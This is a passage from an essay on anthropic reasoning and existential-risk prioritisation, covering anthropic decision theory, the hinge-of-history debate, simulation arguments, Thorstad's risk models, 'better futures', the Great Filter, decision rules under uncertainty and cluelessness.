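| What she cares about | Highest price for the coupon | Rule that gives the same bet |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 67p | SIA |
| Average welfare of her copies | 50p | SSA |
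| Average welfare of her copies and eight other people | 64p | SSA with a wider reference class |
| Only herself, identified by her body | 67p | SIA |
| Only herself, identified by her mind | 50p | SSA |

In the third row, changing the population an average utilitarian cares about changes her bet in the same way that changing the reference class changes the answer under SSA. The last two rows show that even "selfish" is ambiguous. If heads produces a copy in another body, the first selfish agent doesn't care about the copy's losses, while the second treats the copy as herself.

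Armstrong applies the same method to the Presumptuous Philosopher. In his version, the larger universe contains a trillion trillion times as many philosophers as the smaller one, all facing the same bet. A philosopher who cares only about his own winnings bets at even odds. A total utilitarian accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe, even if he thinks it no more probable than the smaller one, because if he is right, all the others win too.

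### Betting on doomsday

For the doomsday argument, Armstrong imagines two coupons. One pays £1 if an event X happens, and X ensures humanity's survival. The other pays £1 if an unrelated event Y happens. Both events have the same probability, p. Since a pound given to one person raises average welfare by 1/N in a population of N, an average utilitarian values the coupons as follows, where L and S are the total populations with and without survival:

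- coupon on X: p/L
- coupon on Y: p × (p/L + (1 − p)/S)

With p = 0.95, L = 200 trillion and S = 200 billion, the coupon on Y is worth 51 times as much to her as the coupon on survival. She would pay up to 95p for the coupon on Y but only 1.9p for the one on survival, matching the 1.9 per cent probability that SSA gives the long future. She fully accepts that survival is 95 per cent likely, but she bets as if doom were almost certain because a pound raises the average less in a huge population. A total utilitarian values a pound equally in either population, so she would pay up to 95p for each coupon.

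The average utilitarian must not also use SSA's 1.9 per cent as her probability, because that would discount the long future twice and reduce what she would pay for the survival coupon to about 0.002p.

She would pay little for a bet on survival, but she may still have good reason to work towards it. Suppose that lives in the short future average 10 points of welfare and the extra lives in the long one would average 12. Raising the chance of the long future by one percentage point then adds about 0.02 points to expected average welfare. If the extra lives also averaged 10, the same increase would add nothing, even though there are nearly 200 trillion of them. For a total utilitarian, it is worth about 2 trillion lives in either case. Population ethics therefore affects the stakes directly, and more strongly than it affects the bets.

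Causal decision theorists, who count only what an act causes, object that buying a coupon on Monday doesn't cause anyone to buy one on Tuesday. Armstrong replies that even they would want their future copies to follow the linked policy. A harder problem is that the people who decide what to do about extinction are not copies of one another. For them he relies on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that come true if all the agents hold them. Agents with different interests may disagree about who should gain most from cooperating, and he leaves open how to divide the gains. He therefore claims that this extension is useful, but not that it is the ideal decision theory.

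The theory also takes the outsider's probabilities as given. Beauty knows her coin is fair, but an estimator's figure for human survival comes partly from a historical record that survivors compiled, and Thomas and Snyder-Beattie disagree about how to read that record. The estimator still needs a view on that dispute before she can choose a policy. If she only wants to know whether humanity will survive, the theory doesn't help, because it only covers which coupon to buy.

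### Whether the present is unusually influential

The size of the future matters to a decision only if the decision can affect that future. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) doubts that people today have exceptional influence. He measures influence by how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. A fund that earns 5 per cent a year above inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it outpaces the world economy by one percentage point a year, its share of the economy grows sevenfold over the same period. Anyone who cares about the very long run therefore has a reason to wait, unless opportunities now are much better than later ones.

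The risk of extinction during the wait weakens this reason only moderately. At the one-in-six hazard per century used earlier, humanity has a 69 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. Allowing for that reduces the 17,000 to about 12,000 and the seven to about five. Today's opportunities would still have to be at least five times as good as later ones, which they could be if spending money now can reduce a danger before it is too late to do so.

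MacAskill's main argument starts from SSA. If there are a trillion trillion people to come, the prior probability that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With a hundred trillion people, it is still one in 100 million. Accepting SIA as well, as he does, doesn't raise this probability, because the argument takes a large future as given and concerns only your place in it.

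Evidence can sometimes overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet you should believe the order you see dealt. MacAskill compares the claim of exceptional influence to finding the pack in perfect order, which should make you suspect that nobody shuffled it. The claim of influence should likewise make you suspect faulty reasoning, because events around us are more vivid than those of other periods, and people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to find the present decisive. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser in ancient China, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify the country at once because such a moment came only once in 10,000 ages.

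Raising a prior of one in 100 million to one in 10 would require evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill notes that this ratio is about three for a well-run medical trial that just reaches conventional statistical significance. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be millions of times stronger.

But we can quantify some of the evidence about our position. We know that we live before anyone has settled space. Suppose that 200 billion people live in that period, out of a trillion trillion in all, and that the million most influential people are all among them. Learning that you live in that period raises your chance of being one of the million from one in a million trillion to 1 in 200,000. If you think it only 10 per cent likely that influence is concentrated in this way, the chance is still 1 in 2 million. This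 evidence removes nearly all of the astronomical improbability without any argument about AI or engineered diseases.

MacAskill accepts that living on a single planet calls for a major update. While civilisation is small, any given sum is a larger share of its resources, and one person can reach almost anyone else immediately. He puts even more weight on rapid growth, which can't last. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So he thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. These facts don't show that the most influential people live now, since people two centuries from now may also be on one planet in a growing economy. If we can pass resources on to those people, we need to compare our influence with theirs.

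He thinks later people will have greater influence, because influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, and held moral views that we would reject. In 1970 nobody had worked out the theory of nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps improving, later people will use the same resources better.

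### Priors when humanity may not survive

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's calculation assumes humanity will survive and settle other star systems. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who called our time the "hinge of history", thought it was decisive because humanity might not survive it. On MacAskill's version of the hinge claim, anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to prevent extinction this century.

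If the number of people still to come is uncertain, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over the possibilities, where N is that number in millions. This can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude more than MacAskill's one in a million trillion. Raising the probability from there to one in 10 means multiplying the odds by about 8,600, which is still a lot to ask of informal arguments but no longer absurd.

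Mogensen also finds the appeal to growing knowledge unclear. Past people shaped the values and abilities of everyone who came later, which looks like a great deal of influence. MacAskill can rank them below us only if much of this counts as investment. He counts time spent creating more altruists as investment, but he seems to treat other lasting changes in values as direct spending. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, a longtermist would only ever invest, so there would be no choice between investing and acting now.

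### Importance as evidence of an early end

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen uses a numerical example to illustrate his argument that our importance is evidence for early extinction. He supposes that there will be either 100 billion people in total or 100 trillion, with priors of 5 and 95 per cent, and that the same 10 billion people, including us, are the most important in either case. Under SSA, the chance of being one of them is 10 per cent in the short history and 0.01 per cent in the long one. Learning that you are one of them therefore raises the probability of the short history from 5 to 98.1 per cent.

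He argues that SIA can't cancel this shift the way it cancels the shift from birth rank. You already know that you are "here, now", in a place that exactly one person occupies whichever history is true. In his view, that knowledge cancels SIA's preference for the long history. It also implies everything relevant about your birth rank but not that you are important, so your importance is new evidence and your rank is not.

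This last step looks doubtful given his own numbers. If you know that your place is occupied in either history, you are among the 100 billion people who exist in both. Ten billion of them are important whether or not anyone comes later, so your chance of being important is 10 per cent in both cases, and learning that you are important should not change how likely you think each history is. SIA as defined earlier gives the same result, because both histories contain the same number of people in your situation.

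Mogensen suggests that someone who does accept the argument can avoid its conclusion by doubting that we have much influence over the long run. If we are powerless, our level of importance is ordinary and needs no explanation. Suppose the estimator starts with a 10 per cent probability that we are powerless, independent of how long history lasts, and that everyone shares our level of importance if we are powerless.

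| Hypothesis | Prior | After updating under SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, we have influence | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Short history, we are powerless | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Long history, we have influence | 85.5% | 0.1% |
| Long history, we are powerless | 9.5% | 90.8% |

Doom is now unlikely, at about 9 per cent, but the one combination in which our efforts could do enormous good is also unlikely. Mogensen leans towards this revision and says he is not sure whether reducing extinction risk would still be a high priority if we accepted it.

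### If many of our copies are simulated

*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) offers another argument that reduces the far future's advantage. If advanced civilisations run many short simulations of people at our stage, most copies of us live in worlds that will soon end. Tomasik counts as a copy any physical structure whose high-level decisions exactly mirror yours. An act that helps people or animals now is therefore repeated in every simulation that includes them, while an act aimed at the far future achieves something only in worlds that have one.

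Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the amount in the far future of an average civilisation. Let F be the share of N that takes place on simulated planets at our stage. If simulators copy each kind of planet in proportion to how common it is, there are FN/E simulated Earths for every real one.

A near-term act then affects E on the real Earth and FN in the simulations. A far-future act affects N, but only once. Tomasik multiplies its value by T, because future experiences may be more intense and easier to shape, and by a discount D, because it is much harder to influence them reliably. The ratio of far-future to near-term value is

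NTD / (E + FN) = TD / (E/N + F)

With no simulations, F is zero and the ratio grows without limit as the future gets larger. With simulations, it can't exceed TD/F, however large N is. Tomasik roughly estimates T at 10^4, D at 10^-3 and F at 10^-6. If E/N is 10^-30, the ratio falls from 10^31 without simulations to 10^7 with them, which still favours the far future, as he acknowledges. With his values of T and D, the ratio would favour the far future whatever F was, since TD is 10 and F can't exceed one. It favours the near term only if TD is smaller than F, for example if T is 1, D is one in a million and F is one in 10,000.

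When F is known, Tomasik gets the same ratio whether you think of yourself as one person who may be simulated or as all your copies at once. The two approaches give different results when F is uncertain. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that F is 10^-6 and a 99 per cent chance that nobody runs such simulations. The SSA reference class here is everyone who believes they live on Earth before the settlement of space.

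| How the estimator reasons | Ratio if F is certainly 10^-6 | Ratio if there is only a 1% chance of that |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only her own act | 10^7 | 10^31 |
| SIA, counting only her own act | 10^7 | 10^9 |
| All her copies' acts, with no anthropic probability | 10^7 | 10^9 |

Under SSA she is probably not simulated, so she can nearly ignore the possibility. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a probability of about 20 per cent from Bostrom's work, and on this reasoning even that would reduce the far future's weight by only a fifth. Under SIA the 1 per cent hypothesis becomes almost certain. The third row reaches the same figure by counting the good that all the copies do, without changing any probability. So the choice of rule changes the ratio by a factor of 10^22, far more than any plausible revision of T or D would.

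The argument works only if most simulations are short, which Tomasik expects because long ones would take so much computing power. They must also include the people or animals that a near-term act helps. A simulation of a single party, with no world outside the building, contains nobody in a distant country to help. The simulated beings must be conscious, and a thousand identical lives must matter more than one. Someone who rejects this last assumption will give less weight to repeated good deeds, but must also discount any repetition in the far future.

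The copies must also make the same choice as you. If small differences between a brain and its simulation often changed decisions, your decision would be weak evidence of what the others did. Tomasik replies that if you can't tell which of many different minds you are, and most of them are simulated, you are probably simulated, and the same ratio follows. But that reply treats you as one person with an uncertain location, so when F is uncertain, you again have to choose between the first two rows of the table.

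## Ranking risks under deep uncertainty

An estimator who has put a probability on each risk still has to decide where to spend the next sum of money. The value of spending it on one risk is how far the money lowers that risk, multiplied by the chance that humanity survives the other risks and by the value of the future if humanity survives. Suppose she has $100 million and three independent risks threaten humanity this century.

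| Danger | Chance of extinction | Share of the risk that $100 million removes | Chance of surviving the other two | Survival gained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 10% | 1/500 | 98% | 0.020 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1/50 | 90% | 0.036 |
| Natural disaster | 0.01% | 1/2 | 88% | 0.004 |

The money should go towards reducing the risk from pandemics. AI poses five times as much risk, but the same money would remove only a tenth as large a share of it, so the total reduction would be half as much. The money could halve the risk from natural disasters, but that risk is already very small.

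The fourth column matters more as risks grow. A high estimate of one risk is a reason to do less about the others. For example, if rogue AI had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, pandemic work would gain only 0.004 points, because most of the people it saved from disease would be killed by the AI anyway.

The table also applies only to the next $100 million. Forethought's *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) assumes that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. On this assumption, an extra dollar achieves ten times as much on a problem that has received $10 million as on an equally tractable one that has received $100 million. If a doubling solved only 1 per cent of a problem, solving 10 per cent would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources.

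### Why a higher risk may not deserve more effort

The value of the future also depends on how dangerous it is. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model in which the chance of extinction is r in every century and each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20 per cent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With r at 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

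Now suppose somebody cuts the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r.

1. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr.
2. If humanity survives, it gets this century's v and then faces a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which makes v/r in total.
3. The gain is fr × v/r, or fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth half a century, as is halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future being protected. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only v, the value of one century. Thorstad points out that an action which cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

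Pessimism counts against the work if we compare equal cuts in percentage points. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 0.2 per cent. Making the model more generous tends to widen this gap, as the values of a 10 per cent cut show:

| Assumption | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century has the same value | 0.1v | 0.1v |
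| The nth century is worth n times as much | 0.5v | 50v |
| The nth century is worth n² times as much | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Constant value, but the cut applies to every century | 0.56v | 56v |

The future can be valuable despite high risk now if the risk later falls, as it does on the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the perilous period and 0.1 per cent afterwards, and let v be the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16v if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. Thorstad gives the analogy of a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, who should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend but would do better to enjoy the remaining days if it lasts a year.

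Whether a bigger risk deserves more effort also depends on how long the perilous period lasts. If it lasts two centuries, a 10 per cent cut in risk is worth about eight times as much when the perilous risk is 20 per cent as when it is 2 per cent. If it lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth only an eighth as much at 20 per cent as at 2 per cent. Anyone who argues that a risk deserves high priority because it is high therefore needs a reason to think the danger will end soon.

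A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thinks Thorstad is too pessimistic about how far risk can fall. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would make it practically impossible for humanity to survive ten billion years, which the commenter finds absurd. The commenter also argues that engineers routinely make aircraft and rockets safer by larger factors than the one Thorstad doubts. But engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, and humans could not learn from their own extinction in the same way.

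According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad also objects to estimates that assume an action reduces the *cumulative* risk over the whole future. An action can't raise the chance of humanity lasting a billion years by one in a million unless that chance is at least one in a million afterwards. Even this small-sounding change therefore assumes an extremely safe future, in which the risk averages no more than about 1.4 in a million per century over ten million centuries.

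None of this makes reducing extinction risk a poor use of money, because a century of everybody's lives is worth a lot. The US government estimates that Americans would together pay about $10 million to prevent one death among them. Forethought uses this figure to calculate that the country should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in it. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in an economic model of AI, where a planner acting on behalf of humanity would pay large sums to reduce even a low risk of doom. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all, unless wealth can make people better off without limit. Thorstad's result weakens the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically better than anything else, but governments could still be spending far too little on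 it.

### Survival or a better singleton

So far every surviving future has counted as equally good, although a singleton could be a tyranny. Take the earlier two-by-two table, in which humanity has a 74 per cent chance of survival and 43 per cent of surviving worlds have a singleton. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of those singletons are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0.1, and that multipolar worlds are worth 0.5. The average surviving world is then worth

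0.43 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) + 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.52

One more percentage point of survival adds 0.01 × 0.52, or 0.0052. One more point on the chance that a surviving singleton is good raises the value of 1% of those worlds from 0.1 to 1, which adds 0.01 × 0.74 × 0.43 × 0.9, or 0.0029. A point of survival is therefore worth about 1.8 times as much as a point on the singleton's character. If it takes more than 1.8 times the resources, she should work on the singleton's character instead.

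The earlier argument from long survival put the share of surviving worlds that began with a singleton at 79 per cent. With that share, and survival still at 74 per cent, the two points are worth almost the same. The comparison is even more sensitive to how bad a bad singleton would be:

| Value of a bad singleton | Value of a point of survival relative to a point of P(good \| surviving singleton), if 43% of surviving worlds have singletons | If 79% do |
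|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as good as a multipolar world | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| −0.5, worse than extinction | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Someone who thinks a lasting tyranny could be worse than extinction should prioritise what kind of singleton forms, even if singletons are in the minority.

Some people have already moved in this direction. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift of priority from AI takeover to extreme concentration of power among humans. One reported reason is that making AI systems share human goals looks more promising than some people had expected. A human dictatorship would mostly reduce the quality of the future rather than the chance of survival, since human rulers usually need other people alive.

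### The case for better futures

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) makes the general case for improving the futures in which humanity survives. The series, part of which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers. S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

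MacAskill illustrates this with S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent. An extra percentage point of S adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, while an extra point of F adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, which is eight times as much. Making survival certain would gain 2 per cent of the best feasible value, the same as raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as much as making survival certain.

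The singleton example favoured survival mainly because its average surviving world was worth 0.52 instead of 0.1. Improving singletons also raises F, but each extra point on the chance that a singleton is good adds only about 0.4 points to F, since most surviving worlds have no singleton. The main disagreement is over how high F is. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the best futures are a narrow target, and that a world without today's obvious evils could still achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. If such a world were instead close to the best, and F were 90 per cent, a point of survival would be slightly more valuable than a point of F.

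Forethought also argues against giving survival priority because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways too. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, Bayes' rule gives a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run. The expected F in the worlds they save is therefore 1.9 per cent. Forethought compares this with an average of 10 per cent, but the average among worlds that survive anyway is 12 per cent, because well-run worlds are more likely to survive.

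The correlation could also go the other way. If a given amount of computing power can support far more intelligence than we now know how to get from it, AI takeover is more likely, but the future saved by preventing it could also be more valuable. Forethought thinks this effect is probably weaker but calls the matter debatable.

A point of F may also be much harder to gain than a point of S, and both MacAskill and Forethought consider this the weakest part of their case. One company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers without permission. Giving rights to AI systems or dividing up the resources of space would need laws, and probably treaties. Much of this work could also come too late if AI progresses quickly. But Forethought guesses that improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times as neglected as ensuring survival, and recalls that work on AI takeover looked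 hopeless a decade ago. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter asks whether that work has made us any safer. The question is fair, because a field can grow and its members can find things to do without reducing the problem.

Other critics question the goal of a near-best future. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the central argument surprisingly robust but argues that the series speculates too much about how the future will go. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a remote island. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), one participant replies that if we will probably miss the island, we should improve the ship so that it reliably finds better waters. The disagreement may be smaller than it appears, because MacAskill himself aims for "viatopia", a condition in which society can steer itself towards very good outcomes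 without choosing one in advance. For singletons, both approaches favour the same work, such as keeping power divided and making early decisions temporary.

MacAskill opposes Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, under which people who care equally about all times should put reducing existential risk above everything else. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that the rule would be right if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, since making a good future more likely would then mean avoiding a worthless one. The multipolar worlds in the example, with a value of 0.5, don't fit that pattern. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* answers that most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than a tenth of the possible value, and so would be existential catastrophes. On that view, preventing a bad singleton already counts as work on existential risk. The results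 of the example's calculations are the same whichever label the estimator uses.

### What a late filter implies for action

A late Great Filter seems to be a reason both to put more effort into survival and to give up. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, calculates that if even a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, humanity's chance of expanding is below 1 per cent. He has also argued that the larger the remaining filter, the more careful we should be. But if almost no civilisation has ever got through, our own precautions will probably fail too.

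*Future filter fatalism* (Shulman 2012) compares this to a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting there. Whatever plan we adopt, other civilisations have probably adopted it too, so our choosing it is evidence that it doesn't work. This evidence is stronger the more common the plan is. If a fraction *a* of civilisations adopt the plan and their chance of getting through is *s*, the overall chance *q* must be at least *a* × *s*, so *s* can't exceed *q*/*a*. Suppose *q* is one in a million. A plan that half of all civilisations try can then succeed at most twice in a million attempts, but one that only 1 in 10,000 try could succeed up to 1 per cent of the time.

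A late filter is therefore a reason to prefer unusual plans to obvious ones. Knowing about the filter is no help, since many other civilisations must have worked it out. This advice would be hard to follow, because we have no idea which of our plans are unusual.

Whether the filter should raise or lower total effort depends on what the effort does:

| Effect of the effort | Gain if q is 0.5 | Gain if q is 0.005 |
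|---|---|---|
| Prevents 1% of failures | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Raises the chance of success by 1% of itself | 0.5 points | 0.005 points |

The second row is more realistic for ordinary precautions, and there a late filter makes effort by one civilisation a hundred times less valuable. People who say that a bigger danger calls for more effort have the first row in mind, but that row can't describe a measure that most civilisations take. If everyone could prevent 1 per cent of failures, q would be at least 0.01, not 0.005.

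A late filter also leaves more civilisations to benefit. In the earlier example, the early-filter world had two civilisations with a 0.5 chance each, and the late-filter world had 20,000 with a 0.00005 chance each. If every civilisation raised its chance by a relative 1 per cent, each world would gain 0.01 expected expansions. Someone who cares about the total and counts the effects of linked choices, as in anthropic decision theory, therefore has equal reason to act in both worlds. Someone who cares only about humanity has far less reason to act in the late-filter world. The calculation assumes that the civilisations decide alike, which is doubtful for beings who evolved separately.

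The silence is weak evidence about which danger to work on. Natural disasters and expanding AI systems are unlikely to be the filter, which leaves other dangerous technologies and lasting bans on expansion as the main candidates. We can't tell from the silence which of these two is more common. Dangerous technologies require safeguards before they are discovered, while the risk of a permanent ban on expansion requires institutions that can reverse their decisions.

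A late filter would make preventing an AI takeover a lower priority only for someone whose concern is the distant future, because humanity would probably not reach that future even if it avoided the takeover. People alive today would lose just as much in a takeover wherever the filter is.

An estimator should also hesitate to redirect funding based on SIA alone, because its case for a late filter fails if we count simulated observers, as Xu argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. Research on how easily life begins would be a better guide and would help with every plan that depends on where the filter is.

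### Choosing with a range of probabilities

All these comparisons need single figures, but an estimator may have only ranges. Suppose she has to divide a fund between AI safety and pandemic defences. Pandemic defences would raise the chance of human survival by 0.03 percentage points. AI safety work would raise it by 0.1 percentage points if today's methods carry over to much more capable systems, and by 0.005 if they don't. She thinks the chance that they carry over is between 10 and 60 per cent.

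Splitting the fund would add 70 or 20 points. That is slightly more than half of each total, because the first money spent on each problem does the most good. She could also spend a tenth of the fund on tests that show whether the methods carry over, then put the rest into the better option.

| Option | Methods carry over | They don't | Average at 10% | Average at 60% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
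| All on AI safety | 100 | 5 | 14.5 | 62 | 18.8 |
| All on pandemics | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 34.8 |
| Split | 70 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 14.8 |
| Test first | 90 | 27 | 33.3 | 64.8 | 0 |

To maximise *expected value*, she chooses the option with the highest average result, which requires a single probability. Under *minimax regret*, which doesn't require one, she picks the option whose largest regret anywhere in the range is smallest. An option's regret is how far its average result falls short of the best available option's. A *robust* choice does acceptably well however the facts turn out, for instance by adding at least 20 points either way.

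Testing first is the best choice under the first two rules, and it also passes the robustness test. If nobody can run the tests, the rules give different answers. Expected value favours pandemic defences when the probability is below 20 per cent, the split between 20 and 33 per cent, and AI safety above that. Minimax regret favours the split. Robustness rules out putting everything into AI safety but doesn't rank the other two options, and a more cautious version based only on the worst outcome would favour pandemic defences.

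Each rule has a drawback. Expected value requires her to pick a probability she can't defend, and the choice can depend on whether it is 30 or 35 per cent. A robust choice depends on where she sets the minimum, and at 25 points the split would fail too. The result of minimax regret can change when someone suggests an option that she then rejects. Without the tests, it favours the split. If someone adds a fourth plan that gains 70 points if the methods fail and nothing if they work, it favours pandemics, although neither of those two plans has changed.

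Buying information works well here because the tests are cheap, quick and always right. If they were right only 70 per cent of the time, testing first would add about 71 points if the methods carry over and 20 if they don't, almost the same as the split achieves without testing. Information is also useless unless it could change the decision. If she were already 90 per cent sure that the methods carry over, she would put everything into AI safety for an average of 90.5 points, and paying for perfect tests would lower that average to 83.7.

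Taking more time can also provide information. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant wants an immediate international pause in AI development so that people can study how to make the future better. A reply suggests that a pause might be ten times as useful later, once AI systems can help with the study. Both value the information but disagree about when a pause would yield the most.

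### Cluelessness

A more basic objection is that someone choosing which risks to prioritise may not know whether an action helps at all. Greaves distinguishes two forms of this problem. In simple cluelessness, we have no reason to expect one unforeseen result more than another. Helping someone across a road delays a driver, which may affect which children are later conceived, and one of those children could become a dictator. But not helping could do the same with equal likelihood, so these effects cancel out in the expected value. In complex cluelessness, we have real reasons to think the action would help and real reasons to think it would do harm, but no way to weigh them.

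Such cases are common in work that affects singletons. Suppose that stronger international inspections would raise the chance of survival by 0.1 points, but could also make a future world authority better or worse. In the singleton example, the gain in survival is worth 0.0005. If the inspections could change the chance of a good singleton by up to a full point in either direction, that effect is worth between −0.0029 and +0.0029, so the total could be positive or negative. The estimator could be sure that the inspections do good only if she knew that any reduction in the chance of a good singleton was smaller than about 0.18 points, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

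Mogensen shows that the problem can extend even to choices between ordinary charities. Suppose that someone's evidence supports a range of probabilities, and that choosing an option is irrational only if another is better on every probability in the range. If the long-run effects of each option could be very good or very bad, almost nothing is ruled out. Someone could then rationally give to a charity that grants wishes to sick children instead of one that prevents malaria, because the distant effects of saving lives might outweigh the lives saved.

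One reply is that people have to act anyway, so they might as well use their best single estimate. In the inspection case the midpoint of the range is zero, so the decision would depend only on the gain in survival. Greaves would object that the decision-maker has no more reason to choose the midpoint than any other figure, so her evidence doesn't support the answer it gives. That objection seems right when the range is wide and its ends are arbitrary, but it is less convincing when the decision-maker has compared several similar cases and their effects cluster around zero.

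Another reply is to choose actions that aim directly at the long run, hoping the intended effect outweighs the unintended ones. Whether even preventing extinction, which looks like the clearest case, does good or harm depends on what the surviving worlds are like. Forethought accepts that on some moral views the worlds we save could be worse than nothing on average, even if the future as a whole is good, because dangerous worlds may also be the ones that produce suffering on a vast scale. MacAskill reports that many people who work on reducing such suffering find it so difficult that they call themselves clueless. He gives suffering perhaps four to ten times the weight of happiness, but still thinks, without much confidence, that working towards very good futures deserves priority.

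She could also look for actions that are good on every estimate she takes seriously. Testing whether a safety method works comes close, but the result could encourage a developer to move faster. Some doubt usually remains, though she can often narrow the range of estimates by changing the plan. For example, if the inspectors' powers expired after twenty years unless every member state renewed them, the inspections would keep most of their early benefit and be much less likely to become a permanent tyranny.
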